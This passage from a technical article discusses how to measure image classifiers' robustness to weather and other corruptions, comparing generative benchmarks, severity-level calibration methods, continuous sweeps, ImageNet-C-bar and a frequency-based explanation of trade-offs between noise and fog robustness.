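In one experiment, they trained the autoencoder on CIFAR-10 pictures with twelve of the standard corruptions at level 5. The closest match to a corrupted picture in S(x) had an average squared error of 0.005 per pixel, compared with 0.029 for a random member of S(x). If pixel values run from 0 to 1, these are typical errors of 0.07 and 0.17. A classifier trained on random members of S(x) classified 90.5 per cent of corrupted pictures correctly, compared with 87.7 per cent for one trained on the corruptions themselves and 67.0 per cent for one trained in the ordinary way.

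Wong and Kolter used photographs of a thousand scenes, each under 25 lighting conditions, to train networks that label materials such as fabric and plastic. Training on the real photographs gave 45.2 per cent accuracy, while training on lighting produced by a generative model gave 41.5 per cent. The model was more useful for worst-case robustness, when they combined it with a search for inputs to the model that made the network less accurate.

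Matched pairs of images showing the same scene in clear and bad weather are scarce, because photographers can control lighting but not weather. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) calls such pairs practically impossible to get from real sensors. Its method replays the same traffic under different weather in CARLA, a driving simulator, and then uses generative models to make the images more realistic. The pairs match exactly, but most of the weather still originates in a hand-written simulation. CARLA doesn't simulate snow, so a diffusion model adds it.

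### Diffusion models

A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in many steps, usually guided by a text description. Models such as Stable Diffusion learned from huge numbers of captioned web pictures, so a tester can ask for snow without first collecting photographs of it.

Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, tested more than 40 image classifiers on images generated with Stable Diffusion. To control severity, they trained a small set of adjustments ΔW to Stable Diffusion's weights W for each object class and type of change. The model generates images with weights W + s·ΔW, where s = 0 gives the unaltered image and larger values give, for example, heavier snow. They left the adjustments off for the first quarter of the noise-removal steps, which fix the layout, so that the object kept its shape. The benchmark covers 100 ImageNet classes,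 six values of s from 0 to 2.5, and 14 types of change. Six of the changes are snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorm, and the rest are styles such as cartoon and tattoo. Training the 1,400 sets of adjustments took about 2,000 GPU hours.

Averaged over all 14 changes, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 91 per cent at s = 0 to 72 per cent at s = 2.5. To compare the generated weather with real photographs, Dünkel and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on OOD-CV, a dataset with labelled examples of real bad weather. This model's accuracy on generated weather stayed at about 95 per cent up to s = 1.5 and began to fall at s = 2, most of all in fog. Even at the strongest settings, accuracy was higher than on the bad-weather photographs. Dünkel and colleagues suspect that the photographs also differ in image quality, size and noise, which could explain the gap. The generated weather may also be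 too easy, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

In *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) edit real photographs, whereas CNS-Bench generates even its clear pictures. Editing lets them reuse the original pixel labels. A language model changes the weather in a description of the photograph. Their program then computes the starting noise that would reproduce the photograph, and runs the diffusion model forwards from that noise with the new description. They tested 13 segmentation networks this way. Two common training methods, which cut out or swap patches of the image, gave only limited protection against changes in appearance, a category that includes weather, colour and material.

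*IntrinsicWeather* (2025) separates the weather from the scene by estimating the materials, shapes and lighting in a picture, then renders it again under the weather in a text prompt. It also describes WeatherWeaver, a video model that can add or remove weather. Removal offers another way to make pairs, by matching a real foggy picture with a generated clear version, but the model has to fill in whatever the fog hid.

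### Checking the generated images

A generative model can change an object's class while altering the weather, for example by turning a beagle into a fox, which a hand-written fog function can't do. Dünkel and colleagues therefore filter out pictures that no longer show the right class. Their filter uses CLIP and DINOv2, which weren't trained on ImageNet labels, to compare each picture with a caption naming the class and with the unaltered picture. It can raise up to four alarms for each picture, and rejects the picture if it raises at least two. The filter sorted 88 per cent of hand-labelled examples correctly, compared with 65 per cent for a filter that used only captions. The caption filter rejected 36 per cent of the valid pictures, many of them hard to classify, which made a ResNet-50 look more robust than it was. A user study of the final benchmark found that about 1 per cent of the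 pictures didn't show the class.

Even a good filter can favour some classifiers. Several of the classifiers in CNS-Bench are versions of CLIP or DINOv2, and they did well. A large CLIP classifier lost 5 points between s = 0 and s = 2.5, while the ResNet-50 lost about 18. CLIP's much larger training set may explain the difference, but the filter may also have removed pictures that confuse CLIP. Having people check a sample of the rejected pictures would help settle this.

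Objects can also move or change while the label stays correct. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) shows an edit from cloudy to sunny weather that altered the positions and colours of parked cars. A detector that correctly finds the new cars would then be penalised for missing the old ones. *Hard, Yet Reducible* (2026) screens for this by measuring how far object outlines have moved and how well the picture's DINOv2 features still align with those of the original. It sets the limits using clean pictures after harmless geometric changes, so that 99 per cent of them would pass. An evenly foggier picture also passes if its shapes are intact, but very thick fog could fail because a hidden object looks much like a deleted one. The share of pictures rejected at each severity is worth reporting, since a filter that rejects the hardest ones makes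 accuracy appear to fall less.

Testers also need to check that δ orders the weather by severity, because the matching condition doesn't guarantee that moving δ in any particular direction adds snow. Wong and Kolter found that the length of their code z sorted corruptions by type. Cutting the radius from 28 to 5 kept all the defocus blur and JPEG compression but removed snow, frost and fog entirely, so a shorter code didn't produce lighter snow. Dünkel and colleagues tried changing the text prompt gradually, but this failed for some classes and didn't always give a steady increase. One simple check is to generate a series of images from each picture, varying only δ, then shuffle them and ask people to put them back in order.

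The last check is whether the errors come from the weather or from the image generation itself. Dünkel and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 recognised only 68 per cent of Stable Diffusion images with no weather in them, and 74 per cent after they had tuned Stable Diffusion to imitate ImageNet. A tester who compared generated snow images with real clear photographs would wrongly attribute some of these errors to the snow. CNS-Bench avoids this by counting only the errors added relative to s = 0, where the generated images have no weather.

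For a generator that edits photographs, the equivalent control is to run it with a "no change" setting, such as a prompt for the weather already in the picture. Suppose a classifier gets 85 per cent of the original photographs right, 80 per cent after the no-change run and 62 per cent in generated snow. The generator itself accounts for 5 points of the drop, and the snow accounts for the other 18.

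Those 18 points can still include the effect of faults that appear only when the generator adds weather. *RealWeather* (2026), a system that adds fog, rain and snow to driving videos, needed an extra training stage because glare in real pictures made it draw unnatural precipitation. A no-change run wouldn't reveal such faults, so someone also has to look at a sample of the failures.

A classifier trained on a generator's images shouldn't be tested on images from the same generator. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), which edits camouflage onto vehicles, warns that a detector can learn the artefacts of editing instead of the intended change. The same artefacts in the test images could then raise the detector's score.

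### Realism against control

Generative models produce more convincing weather than simple rules. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026) added fog, rain, snow and darkness to 40 clear driving photographs, using two rule-based libraries and four commercial or open generative image editors. Three AI models that can read images judged whether each result looked convincing and kept the original scene intact. They accepted images from the best generative editor about 3.6 times as often as those from the best library. Fog was the easiest condition to imitate, and darkness remained difficult.

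For most conditions, the judges accepted the leading generators' images at least as often as real bad-weather photographs. This doesn't prove that the generated images are as good as real ones, because the judges looked for visible precipitation or wet surfaces in rain, and real rain photographs can be merely gloomy, as those in nuScenes often are. Images that match what people expect rain to look like may therefore be accepted more often than real photographs. Ruck and colleagues also included the simple fog and rain from rule-based libraries in their comparison, but not a depth-aware simulator of the kind that Sakaridis or Halder and their colleagues built. They didn't test how well the generators could be controlled, so a high acceptance rate doesn't show that a generator can produce a requested amount of rain.

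Hand-written functions still give testers more control than generative models do. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses them to test three vehicle detectors under combinations of fog, rain, snow and low light. Its fog has a transmission of exp(−0.06·s·d) at distance d, so s = 0.5 means β = 0.03 per metre, or about 100 m of visibility. Raising the level of rain or snow adds particles to those already in the picture, so the levels are in order by construction. In fog at s = 0.5 and the dimmest light, the detector with the best score in clear conditions was the only one of the three to miss the required standard. Because β is measured per metre, an operator can relate that failure to a visibility reading, allowing for errors in the estimated distances, whereas a CNS-Bench setting such as s = 2 has no physical unit.

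A generator's range also depends on its training data. In one of Robey and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training gave 52.0 per cent accuracy on CURE-TSR's snowy signs. Training with a generator that had learned CURE-TSR's own simulated snow raised this to 74.5 per cent, but a generator that had learned ImageNet-C's simulated snow raised it only to 62.2 per cent, less than half the gain. Models trained on web images learn from far more varied pictures, but those captioned "heavy snow" probably show more dramatic weather than a traffic camera records on an ordinary winter morning.

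For fog, then, a tester with reasonable distance estimates has little reason to give up the formula's control over β, the attenuation coefficient. A generator is more useful for wet roads, gloom and settled snow, where the alternative is often to leave the effect out. Its images can show that a classifier has trouble with wet roads, and which ones to look at first, but not how much rain it takes to cause the trouble.

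## Setting and checking severity levels

Whoever writes a corruption function can choose any parameter values for each severity level, so level 3 has no fixed meaning. Level 3 noise can be stronger in one benchmark than in another, and within a single benchmark, level 3 fog and level 3 noise can do very different amounts of damage.

### CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C

CIFAR-10-C is a version of ImageNet-C for CIFAR-10, whose pictures are 32 pixels wide. Its corruptions have the same names and five severity levels, but the settings in YAMLE's copy of the code are much milder.

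| Corruption and parameter | CIFAR-10-C, levels 1 to 5 | ImageNet-C, levels 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, σ | 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.10 | 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26, 0.38 |
| Fog, strength a | 0.2, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.5 | 1.5, 2, 2.5, 2.5, 3 |
| Contrast, share kept | 75%, 50%, 40%, 30%, 15% | 40%, 30%, 20%, 10%, 5% |
| JPEG, quality setting | 80, 65, 58, 50, 40 | 25, 18, 15, 10, 7 |

The strongest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C, σ = 0.10, lies between levels 1 and 2 of ImageNet-C. CIFAR-10-C's strongest fog has the same strength constant, 1.5, as ImageNet-C's weakest. Its heaviest JPEG compression uses a higher quality setting than any level of ImageNet-C.

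Image size justifies part of the difference. An object that fills the same share of the frame covers 49 times as many pixels in an image 224 pixels wide as in one 32 pixels wide. Averaging over the object reduces independent noise by the square root of the number of pixels, so the larger image could have up to seven times as much noise for the same effect. The real allowance is probably smaller, because a classifier does more than average over the object. But averaging doesn't restore contrast lost to fog, so the fog in CIFAR-10-C really is thinner.

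YAMLE has a third set of values for pictures 64 pixels wide, with σ = 0.18 at level 5. At 65 pixels it switches to the ImageNet-C values, which more than doubles the noise at level 5. Anyone testing pictures of an unusual size should set the parameters directly and report them.

### What each level does to a picture

To find out how strong the levels are, Becker and colleagues measured PSNR, LPIPS and SSIM (which compares local structure) for all 19 ImageNet-C corruptions on COCO photographs. The table gives PSNR in decibels, with LPIPS in brackets. Lower PSNR and higher LPIPS mean more damage.

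| Corruption | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 22.3 (0.329) | 19.0 (0.419) | 15.8 (0.513) | 13.1 (0.595) | 10.6 (0.664) |
| Fog | 13.9 (0.206) | 12.9 (0.255) | 12.3 (0.311) | 12.2 (0.340) | 11.8 (0.404) |
| Frost | 12.4 (0.248) | 10.6 (0.342) | 9.7 (0.394) | 10.3 (0.403) | 9.8 (0.434) |
| Saturation | 22.9 (0.112) | 20.8 (0.187) | 22.9 (0.083) | 15.5 (0.256) | 12.7 (0.337) |
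| Elastic transformation | 14.4 (0.424) | 12.8 (0.511) | 18.7 (0.207) | 18.6 (0.332) | 18.2 (0.404) |

The increase in severity from level 1 to level 5 varies widely between types of corruption. Gaussian noise gets worse by 11.7 decibels but fog by only 2.2. Root-mean-square pixel error rises from 0.08 to 0.29 for noise and from 0.20 to 0.26 for fog. A graph of accuracy against fog level will therefore tend to look flat, even for a classifier that is sensitive to fog.

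Some levels are also milder than the level below them. By PSNR, frost is milder at level 4 than at level 3, for the reason given in the section on rain and snow. For saturation, levels 1 and 2 reduce the colour in a picture, while levels 3 to 5 increase it. Level 3 is milder than level 2 by both measures in the table.

The elastic transformation's PSNR jumps from 12.8 to 18.7 decibels between levels 2 and 3. In YAMLE's copy, levels 1 and 2 move three anchor points by up to 10 and 20 per cent of the picture's width, which shifts or skews the whole scene. Levels 3 to 5 move them by at most 2 per cent and add fine ripples. PSNR compares pixels at the same position, so a shifted picture scores low even if the object is still clear.

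Which of two corruptions is stronger can also depend on the measure. Fog at level 1 causes more pixel error than Gaussian noise at level 3 (13.9 against 15.8 decibels), but its LPIPS is far lower (0.206 against 0.513). Fog changes brightness over large areas and leaves many edges intact, whereas noise adds false detail everywhere, which probably disturbs the network features that LPIPS compares. Becker and colleagues present all three measures as ways to describe distortion and warn against using them to estimate how hard a picture is to recognise.

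The same measurements can also be used to compare toolkits. ARNIQA, a system for judging image quality, has its own Gaussian blur with five levels. Level 1 leaves the picture unchanged, and level 3 does about as much damage as level 1 in ImageNet-C (a PSNR of 27.4 against 27.5 decibels). SSIM is less reliable for this comparison. At level 5 the two blurs have similar PSNR and LPIPS, but the reported loss of SSIM is twelve times larger for ARNIQA's. This gap probably comes from different settings in the SSIM calculation, so a published SSIM target is useful only with the code that computed it.

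Measuring the severity levels can also expose broken distortion functions. Five of the 24 ARNIQA distortions had no measurable effect on PSNR at any level. ARNIQA's JPEG compression had a PSNR of 0.5 decibels at level 5, which is a root-mean-square error of 0.95 on a scale where turning a white picture black gives 1. Compression alone can't cause an error that large, so the cause is probably a mistake in scaling the pixel values. Becker and colleagues found that ARNIQA's distortions generally harmed object detectors less than ImageNet-C's did, and the five distortions with no measurable effect may account for part of the difference.

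### Physical units

When a corruption can be measured in a physical unit, the tester can define severity levels in that unit, such as fog with a visibility of 600, 300 and 150 metres. An operator can compare these levels with instrument readings, and another laboratory can reproduce them. *CrowdCC* (Hasan and Peng, 2026), a test of programs that count people in crowds, takes a similar approach to low light, with three levels that cut the exposure to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 of its original value.

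The length of a blur or streak in pixels means little without the size of the image. *AegisBench* (2026), a test of person detection for aerial search and rescue, specifies these lengths per 1,000 pixels of the image's longer side. Hasan and Peng scale motion blur to the typical distance between neighbouring heads. Their strongest setting, a quarter of that distance, is about 4 pixels in a dataset where heads are 17 pixels apart and 8 pixels in one where they are 33 apart. For a classifier, blur could sensibly be scaled to the width of the object, if the dataset records it.

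Physical units don't make different corruptions comparable, because nobody can say what visibility in fog corresponds to an exposure of 0.4. Equal steps in a unit also may not make classification harder by equal amounts. But both problems matter mainly to someone who wants a single score across all corruptions, which an operator deciding when to switch off a road camera doesn't need.

### Equal image distance

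Another method is to choose a target value of an image measure for each level and adjust every corruption until it reaches that value. Kar and colleagues matched their depth-aware corruptions to the average SSIM of ImageNet-C in this way. For corruptions with no counterpart there, they kept the levels within a similar range of SSIM. The method takes little effort and needs neither human volunteers nor a classifier.

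Calibrating severity levels with image-similarity measures doesn't make corruptions equally hard for a classifier. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* calibrates the levels of ten corruptions with PSNR and SSIM. One of the three classifiers tested scored 70 per cent on clean ImageNet pictures. At level 5, the same classifier scored 47 per cent when patches of the picture were masked and 5 per cent under Gaussian noise.

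How bad an image looks is also a poor guide to how much a corruption will lower accuracy. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested models that answer questions about images, using three severity levels for most corruptions. Averaged over nine models, the strongest darkening lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, while the weakest frosted-glass blur lowered it by 8.1. The darkened image looks much worse than the blurred one, but its shapes are intact, whereas glass blur scrambles fine detail.

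### Human recognition

A tester can also set levels by how well people recognise the object. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, argue that a corruption too weak to affect people shouldn't affect a classifier either. They measured strength with visual information fidelity (VIF), an estimate of how much of the original's visual information survives. Visual change, Δv, is 1 − VIF, so 0 means no loss and 1 means that nothing is left. They found the limit of human tolerance as follows:

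1. Corrupt 1,000 pictures at random strengths and calculate Δv for each.
2. Show each picture to five people for a fifth of a second and ask whether it contains a car.
3. Sort the answers into bands of Δv and fit a smooth curve to the accuracy.
4. Find the Δv at which accuracy drops significantly below accuracy on the originals.

The experiment was repeated for eight corruptions, with about 2,000 participants in all. The limit on ImageNet pictures was 0.77 for reduced contrast, 0.84 for frost and 0.91 for Gaussian noise. Two random subsets, each with 60 per cent of the pictures, gave matching curves, so the limits should apply to new pictures of the same kind. They don't apply to other datasets; the limit for frost was only 0.61 on CIFAR-10's small pictures.

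The human limit gives the tester a pass mark as well as a severity level. Within that limit, the classifier should be as accurate as it is on clean pictures. ResNet-50 lost only 0.45 percentage points of accuracy under Gaussian noise, but Hu and colleagues still failed it because, given the sampling error, the true loss could have been as much as 1.5 points.

However, the limits depend on the question people are asked. They can still recognize a car in an image too degraded for them to name the model, and many ImageNet classes are that specific. A larger experiment would also tend to set lower limits, because it can detect smaller drops in accuracy. The eight corruptions did not include fog, rain or snow, so a weather test needs a separate trial with volunteers.

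### Equal error of a reference model

To make corruptions equally difficult for machines, testers can set the levels using a reference classifier. For example, they could strengthen each corruption until the classifier's accuracy falls to 60 per cent, and call that level 3. Li and colleagues took a related approach when they calibrated LAION-C against chance performance.

Calibrating the levels against a reference classifier spreads them over a useful range, which helps separate good classifiers from bad ones. But it builds the reference's weaknesses into the test. If the reference handles fog unusually badly, level 3 fog will be thin, and every other classifier will look good in fog. The reference will appear equally robust to fog, rain, snow and noise. Using the average of several different kinds of classifier reduces this bias. The parameters have to stay fixed afterwards, because recalibrating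 against a newer reference would change the meaning of every level.

### Statistics of real weather photographs

No single physical unit determines how rain or snow looks, so Hasan and Peng compared simulated weather with photographs labelled as rain or snow in JHU-Crowd++, a collection of crowd pictures. They looked for simple statistics that distinguish these photographs from clear-weather ones, and chose contrast and colour saturation for rain, and brightness and colour saturation for snow. They required every simulated level to fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real photographs on both statistics.

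The percentile limits keep the simulation from producing weather that no camera has recorded, which is a risk when someone picks five levels by eye. They also exclude the most extreme tenth of real photographs at each end, where a camera may be most likely to fail.

Unrealistic rain can pass the check. A plain grey wash over the picture, with no streaks, could have the right contrast and saturation. In CrowdCC the density setting for rain streaks triples from the lightest level to the heaviest, but neither statistic measures streak density directly. Hasan and Peng acknowledge that the check doesn't show whether models would rank the same way in real weather. Adding more statistics, such as the length and direction of fine lines, would make the check stricter.

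### Checking the order

Testers should check that the levels run from weak to strong, whichever method sets them. *AegisBench* uses an image statistic for each corruption and requires its average over 20 fixed pictures to move in one direction from level 1 to level 3. Eight of the nine corruptions passed directly. A check like this takes minutes and would have shown that the saturation and elastic levels in ImageNet-C do not run from weak to strong.

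For an individual picture, a higher level can still do less harm than a lower one. *AegisBench* includes the level in the seed, so each level gets a new random pattern, and the one drawn at level 2 may happen to do more harm than the one drawn at level 3. Reusing one seed for all levels of a picture avoids much of this. Apart from clipping, Gaussian noise at σ = 0.12 is then the σ = 0.08 pattern multiplied by 1.5.

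A second check is whether error rises with the severity level. In CrowdCC, the average error increased at every step for all 23 corruptions. If a classifier does better at a higher level, the tester should look at the images before concluding that the scale is wrong. The classifier may be more accurate on one kind of damage than another, as could happen with the two kinds of elastic distortion.

### Continuous sweeps

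Five levels show accuracy at five points. A continuous sweep instead gives each test picture its own random strength and fits a curve through the results. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, did this for 14 corruptions, using the same Δv as Hu and colleagues. Their score is the area under the accuracy curve,

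R = ∫₀¹ s(v) dv,

where s(v) is the smoothed accuracy at visual change v. A classifier that is always right would score 1. The integral gives every part of the range equal weight, however many test pictures happen to fall there.

They also divided the range of Δv into 40 bands and counted how many contained at least 20 pictures. For the nine ImageNet-C corruptions they examined, the benchmark's coverage of the range went from 33 per cent (motion blur and glass blur) to 59 per cent (brightness). Almost none of its Gaussian noise pictures had a Δv below 0.5.

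That gap affected the comparison of classifiers. On ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise, two versions of a network called NoisyMix had almost the same accuracy, but the newer one did better over the full range. In another pair, the network with the higher ImageNet-C accuracy scored lower over the full range. Shen and colleagues conclude that testing at a few fixed settings can bias an evaluation. Their equal weighting is also a choice, since there is no natural reason for every value of Δv to be equally common. They allow for other weightings, such as emphasising heavy snow for a system used in the Arctic.

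A sweep needs fewer pictures but gives a less precise result at any one strength. ImageNet-C uses 250,000 pictures per corruption, while Shen and colleagues used 50,000. Dividing 50,000 pictures evenly among 40 bands leaves 1,250 per band. When accuracy is 50 per cent, this gives a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, compared with 0.2 points for 50,000 pictures at a single level. Fitting a smooth curve recovers some of the lost precision by using data from neighbouring bands.

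Sampling a corruption's parameter evenly doesn't spread the visual change (Δv) evenly. For shot noise, Shen and colleagues' test covered only 59 per cent of the range, because even small parameter values caused a lot of visual change. Testers can use a short trial run to find where Δv changes fastest, then take more samples there.

Sweeps also show how a classifier fails. Dünkel and colleagues define the failure point as the lowest strength at which a classifier gets one of their generated pictures wrong. Failures in snow built up gradually as strength increased, but many pictures in cartoon style failed at about the same strength, s = 1.5. One possible reason is that ImageNet has a class for comic books, and the classifier switches to it once the picture looks enough like a drawing. In painting style, a standard vision transformer was more accurate than the other designs at low strength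 but less accurate at high strength. Dünkel and colleagues therefore recommend publishing accuracy at each strength instead of a single average.

If a fog test uses physical units and the operator requires 90 per cent accuracy, the tester can use the same curve to find the visibility at which accuracy falls to that level.

### Where the scale should stop

It is unfair to expect a classifier to label an image correctly once the object is no longer visible. Level 5 brightness and level 5 Gaussian noise don't hide the object to the same extent, so setting a separate maximum level for each corruption would keep more usable images than dropping level 5 for all of them.

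Human recognition provides one such limit. Shen and colleagues asked 7,718 people to sort corrupted pictures into 16 broad categories and collected about 70,000 answers. Accuracy fell slowly as Δv rose, then rapidly past a turning point that differed between types of corruption. Because people still recognize most pictures up to the turning point, a classifier can reasonably be expected to do so too.

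Pictures beyond the human limit may still contain usable information. Under Gaussian noise, the three best networks were more accurate than people once Δv exceeded 0.85. The participants saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, and longer viewing might have narrowed the gap. It makes sense to report results for these pictures separately, so that they can still help distinguish strong classifiers without lowering the main score.

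The top level can also be too mild. Becker and colleagues note that some detectors stay fairly stable over the five standard levels and get much worse beyond them. Their software can define levels 6 to 10 by continuing at a fixed step in image distance, but most of the underlying functions accept only levels 1 to 5, so the extra levels usually repeat level 5. Testing beyond level 5 then requires changing the functions' parameters.

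### Weighting mild and severe weather

Giving more weight to the milder of the five severity levels can reverse a ranking of classifiers, as it did in the first section's example of light and heavy fog, which used invented numbers.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of model A | 76% | 72% | 60% | 42% | 25% |
| Accuracy of model B | 70% | 67% | 62% | 52% | 44% |
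| A's lead in points | +6 | +5 | −2 | −10 | −19 |
| Equal weights | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Weights for a mild site | 50% | 25% | 15% | 7% | 3% |

With equal weights, A averages 55 per cent and B 59 per cent. With the weights for a mild site, A's average is

0.50 × 76 + 0.25 × 72 + 0.15 × 60 + 0.07 × 42 + 0.03 × 25 = 68.7 per cent,

and the same sum for B gives 66.0 per cent. B leads by 4 points in the first case and A by 2.7 in the second, although neither model has changed.

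The tester doesn't need exact weights to choose between A and B. A leads by at least 5 points at levels 1 and 2 and trails by at most 19 at levels 3 to 5. If levels 3 to 5 together make up a fifth of the pictures, A gains at least 0.8 × 5 = 4 points and loses at most 0.2 × 19 = 3.8. So A has the higher average whenever those three levels make up no more than a fifth of the pictures, regardless of how many pictures are at each one. B may still be the better choice if a mistake in heavy fog would do far more harm than one in light fog. The tester can account for this by multiplying each weight by the harm a mistake would do at that level.

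Realistic weights for the severity levels have to come from records, which use physical units. Many airports log visibility, so a tester who defines fog levels in metres can count how often each occurred near the site. ImageNet-C's fog levels can't be counted this way because they aren't defined in physical units.

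## Choosing the set of corruptions

The choice of corruptions, like the weighting of severity levels, can reverse a ranking of classifiers. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) compares two ways of training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Patch Gaussian adds Gaussian noise to square patches of the training images. AutoAugment applies a mixture of ordinary image operations, such as geometric and contrast changes, that an automatic search chose to reduce error on clean images.

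On ImageNet-C, the network trained with Patch Gaussian had an error rate of 49.3 per cent and the one trained with AutoAugment had 55.0 per cent. On a different set of ten corruptions, about equally hard for an ordinary network, the ranking reversed, with error rates of 56.6 per cent for Patch Gaussian and 55.7 per cent for AutoAugment. The second gap is small but unlikely to be chance, because the standard deviations over five training runs were only 0.4 and 0.3 points.

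### Measuring how similar two corruptions are

A corruption left out of training can still resemble the images a network trained on. In a small experiment on CIFAR-10, Mintun and colleagues trained networks on one kind of augmentation each and tested them on motion blur, which none had trained on. Networks trained on geometric changes did much better than an ordinary network, while those trained on colour changes did no better. The training method overlays several altered copies of a picture, and copies shifted sideways look like a blur when overlaid.

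To measure this kind of similarity, they take a network with ordinary training and read its last hidden layer, the list of numbers f̂(x) from which it picks a label for image x. Each corruption or augmentation t then gets a position

f(t) = E over x of [ f̂(t(x)) − f̂(x) ],

which is the average shift that t causes in those numbers. Two operations that shift them in the same way lie close together, even if their code has nothing in common.

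An augmentation method produces many different alterations, so it covers a region of this space. The obvious measure of its distance from a corruption runs from the centre of one region to the centre of the other, but this predicts errors badly. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur and tested on impulse noise, the distance between centres grew steadily as they reduced the share of impulse noise. The error stayed low until that share was almost zero, because networks can learn from rare examples. Their minimal sample distance therefore uses only the closest augmentation:

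d = min over a of ‖ f(a) − E over c of f(c) ‖.

Here a runs over 100,000 random draws from the augmentation method, and c over random draws of the corruption.

They calculated this distance for 512 combinations of nine basic augmentations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6. It was 0.90 for impulse noise, 0.68 for fog and 0.65 for snow, but only 0.33 for JPEG compression and 0.27 for brightness, so the distance is a poor predictor of error on those two.

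### ImageNet-C-bar

Mintun and colleagues used the same feature space to build ImageNet-C-bar, the set on which AutoAugment came out ahead:

1. They wrote 30 new corruptions at ten strengths each, all mild enough for people to recognise the picture.
2. They assembled 100,000 candidate sets of ten corruptions at five levels. An ordinary network's average error on each set had to be within one percentage point of its error on ImageNet-C.
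3. They measured how far each corruption in a candidate set lay from the nearest one in ImageNet-C.
4. They ranked the 30 corruptions by their average contribution to this distance, repeated the procedure five times, and kept the top ten.

Step 2 limits difficulty because heavier damage tends to lie farther from everything else, and without a limit the search would pick the most destructive settings. The final ten corruptions include several kinds of patterned noise, sine waves, a checkerboard that blanks out squares, sparkles, and a distortion like light passing through rippled water.

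The table gives the percentage of pictures that a ResNet-50 got wrong after each kind of training. Stylized-ImageNet repaints training pictures in other artistic styles, and DeepAugment distorts them inside a neural network.

| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | −0.4 |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | +0.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | +3.4 |
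| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | +7.3 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | +3.2 |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | +5.1 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | +4.4 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | +7.3 |

Patch Gaussian removed 8.8 points of error on ImageNet-C but only 1.1 on the new set. DeepAugment with AugMix removed 17.1 points on ImageNet-C and 9.4 on the new set, so more than half of its benefit carried over. The new set isn't harder in general, since five other networks, whose robustness doesn't come mainly from augmentation, changed by between −3.4 and +1.1 points.

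However, the reversal between Patch Gaussian and AutoAugment depends on two of the ten new corruptions. Without the checkerboard and one of the noise patterns, AutoAugment's error is 57.3 per cent, Patch Gaussian's is 57.2 and ordinary training's is 57.4. Mintun and colleagues also admit that this noise pattern resembles impulse noise, so their distance measure may have misclassified it as dissimilar. ImageNet-C-bar is good evidence that Patch Gaussian's advantage is narrow. An operator can't use it to choose between the two methods for rain, because it includes artificial patterns, such as sine waves, that cameras don't record.

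### Why training on noise can hurt in fog

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, explain such narrow benefits by treating a picture as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves form the broad pattern, such as a bright sky above a dark road, and high-frequency waves form texture and sharp edges. Subtracting the clean picture from the corrupted one shows which frequencies a corruption changes.

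Gaussian noise affects all frequencies equally, but photographs are strongest at low frequencies, so noise mostly obscures fine detail. Many blurs also change mainly the high frequencies, whereas fog and reduced contrast change mainly the low ones. Training on noise teaches a network to rely less on fine detail and more on the broad pattern, which fog disturbs.

The table shows percentage accuracy for ordinary networks and for networks trained with added Gaussian noise, averaged over the five severity levels.

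| Test images | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, noise-trained | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, noise-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96 | 94 | 76 | 74 |
| Shot noise | 68 | 92 | 43 | 68 |
| Impulse noise | 54 | 83 | 42 | 68 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 57 | 80 | 42 | 52 |
| Fog | 90 | 72 | 57 | 47 |
| Contrast | 82 | 57 | 44 | 36 |

A tester who used only noise and blur would recommend noise training for a camera in a foggy harbour, where it would probably do harm. A single score for all weather corruptions could also hide this harm. On CIFAR-10, noise training raised accuracy in simulated snow from 85 to 88 per cent but lowered it in fog by 18 points.

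Yin and colleagues tested the frequency explanation more directly by training ImageNet networks with a filter applied to their input images. Removing high frequencies raised accuracy on frosted-glass blur from 42 to 60 per cent but lowered it on fog from 57 to 40. Removing low frequencies raised accuracy on fog from 57 to 65 per cent and on contrast from 44 to 49, but lowered it on Gaussian noise from 45 to 40. Filtering alone thus produced the same trade-off as noise training.

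The account is less useful for training networks to cope with fog. Yin and colleagues made a "fog noise", random noise with the same average strength at each frequency as CIFAR-10-C's fog, and trained a network on it. Accuracy on level 5 fog dropped from 74 to 46 per cent. They suggest that networks can easily learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, which carry most of a photograph's content. Another likely reason is that the fog function also reduces contrast, which added noise doesn't do.

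AutoAugment avoided the trade-off. Even after Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast operations, it raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 90 to 95 per cent in fog and from 82 to 95 per cent under reduced contrast. It also improved accuracy on every other corruption they tested except pixelation.

### Near-duplicates

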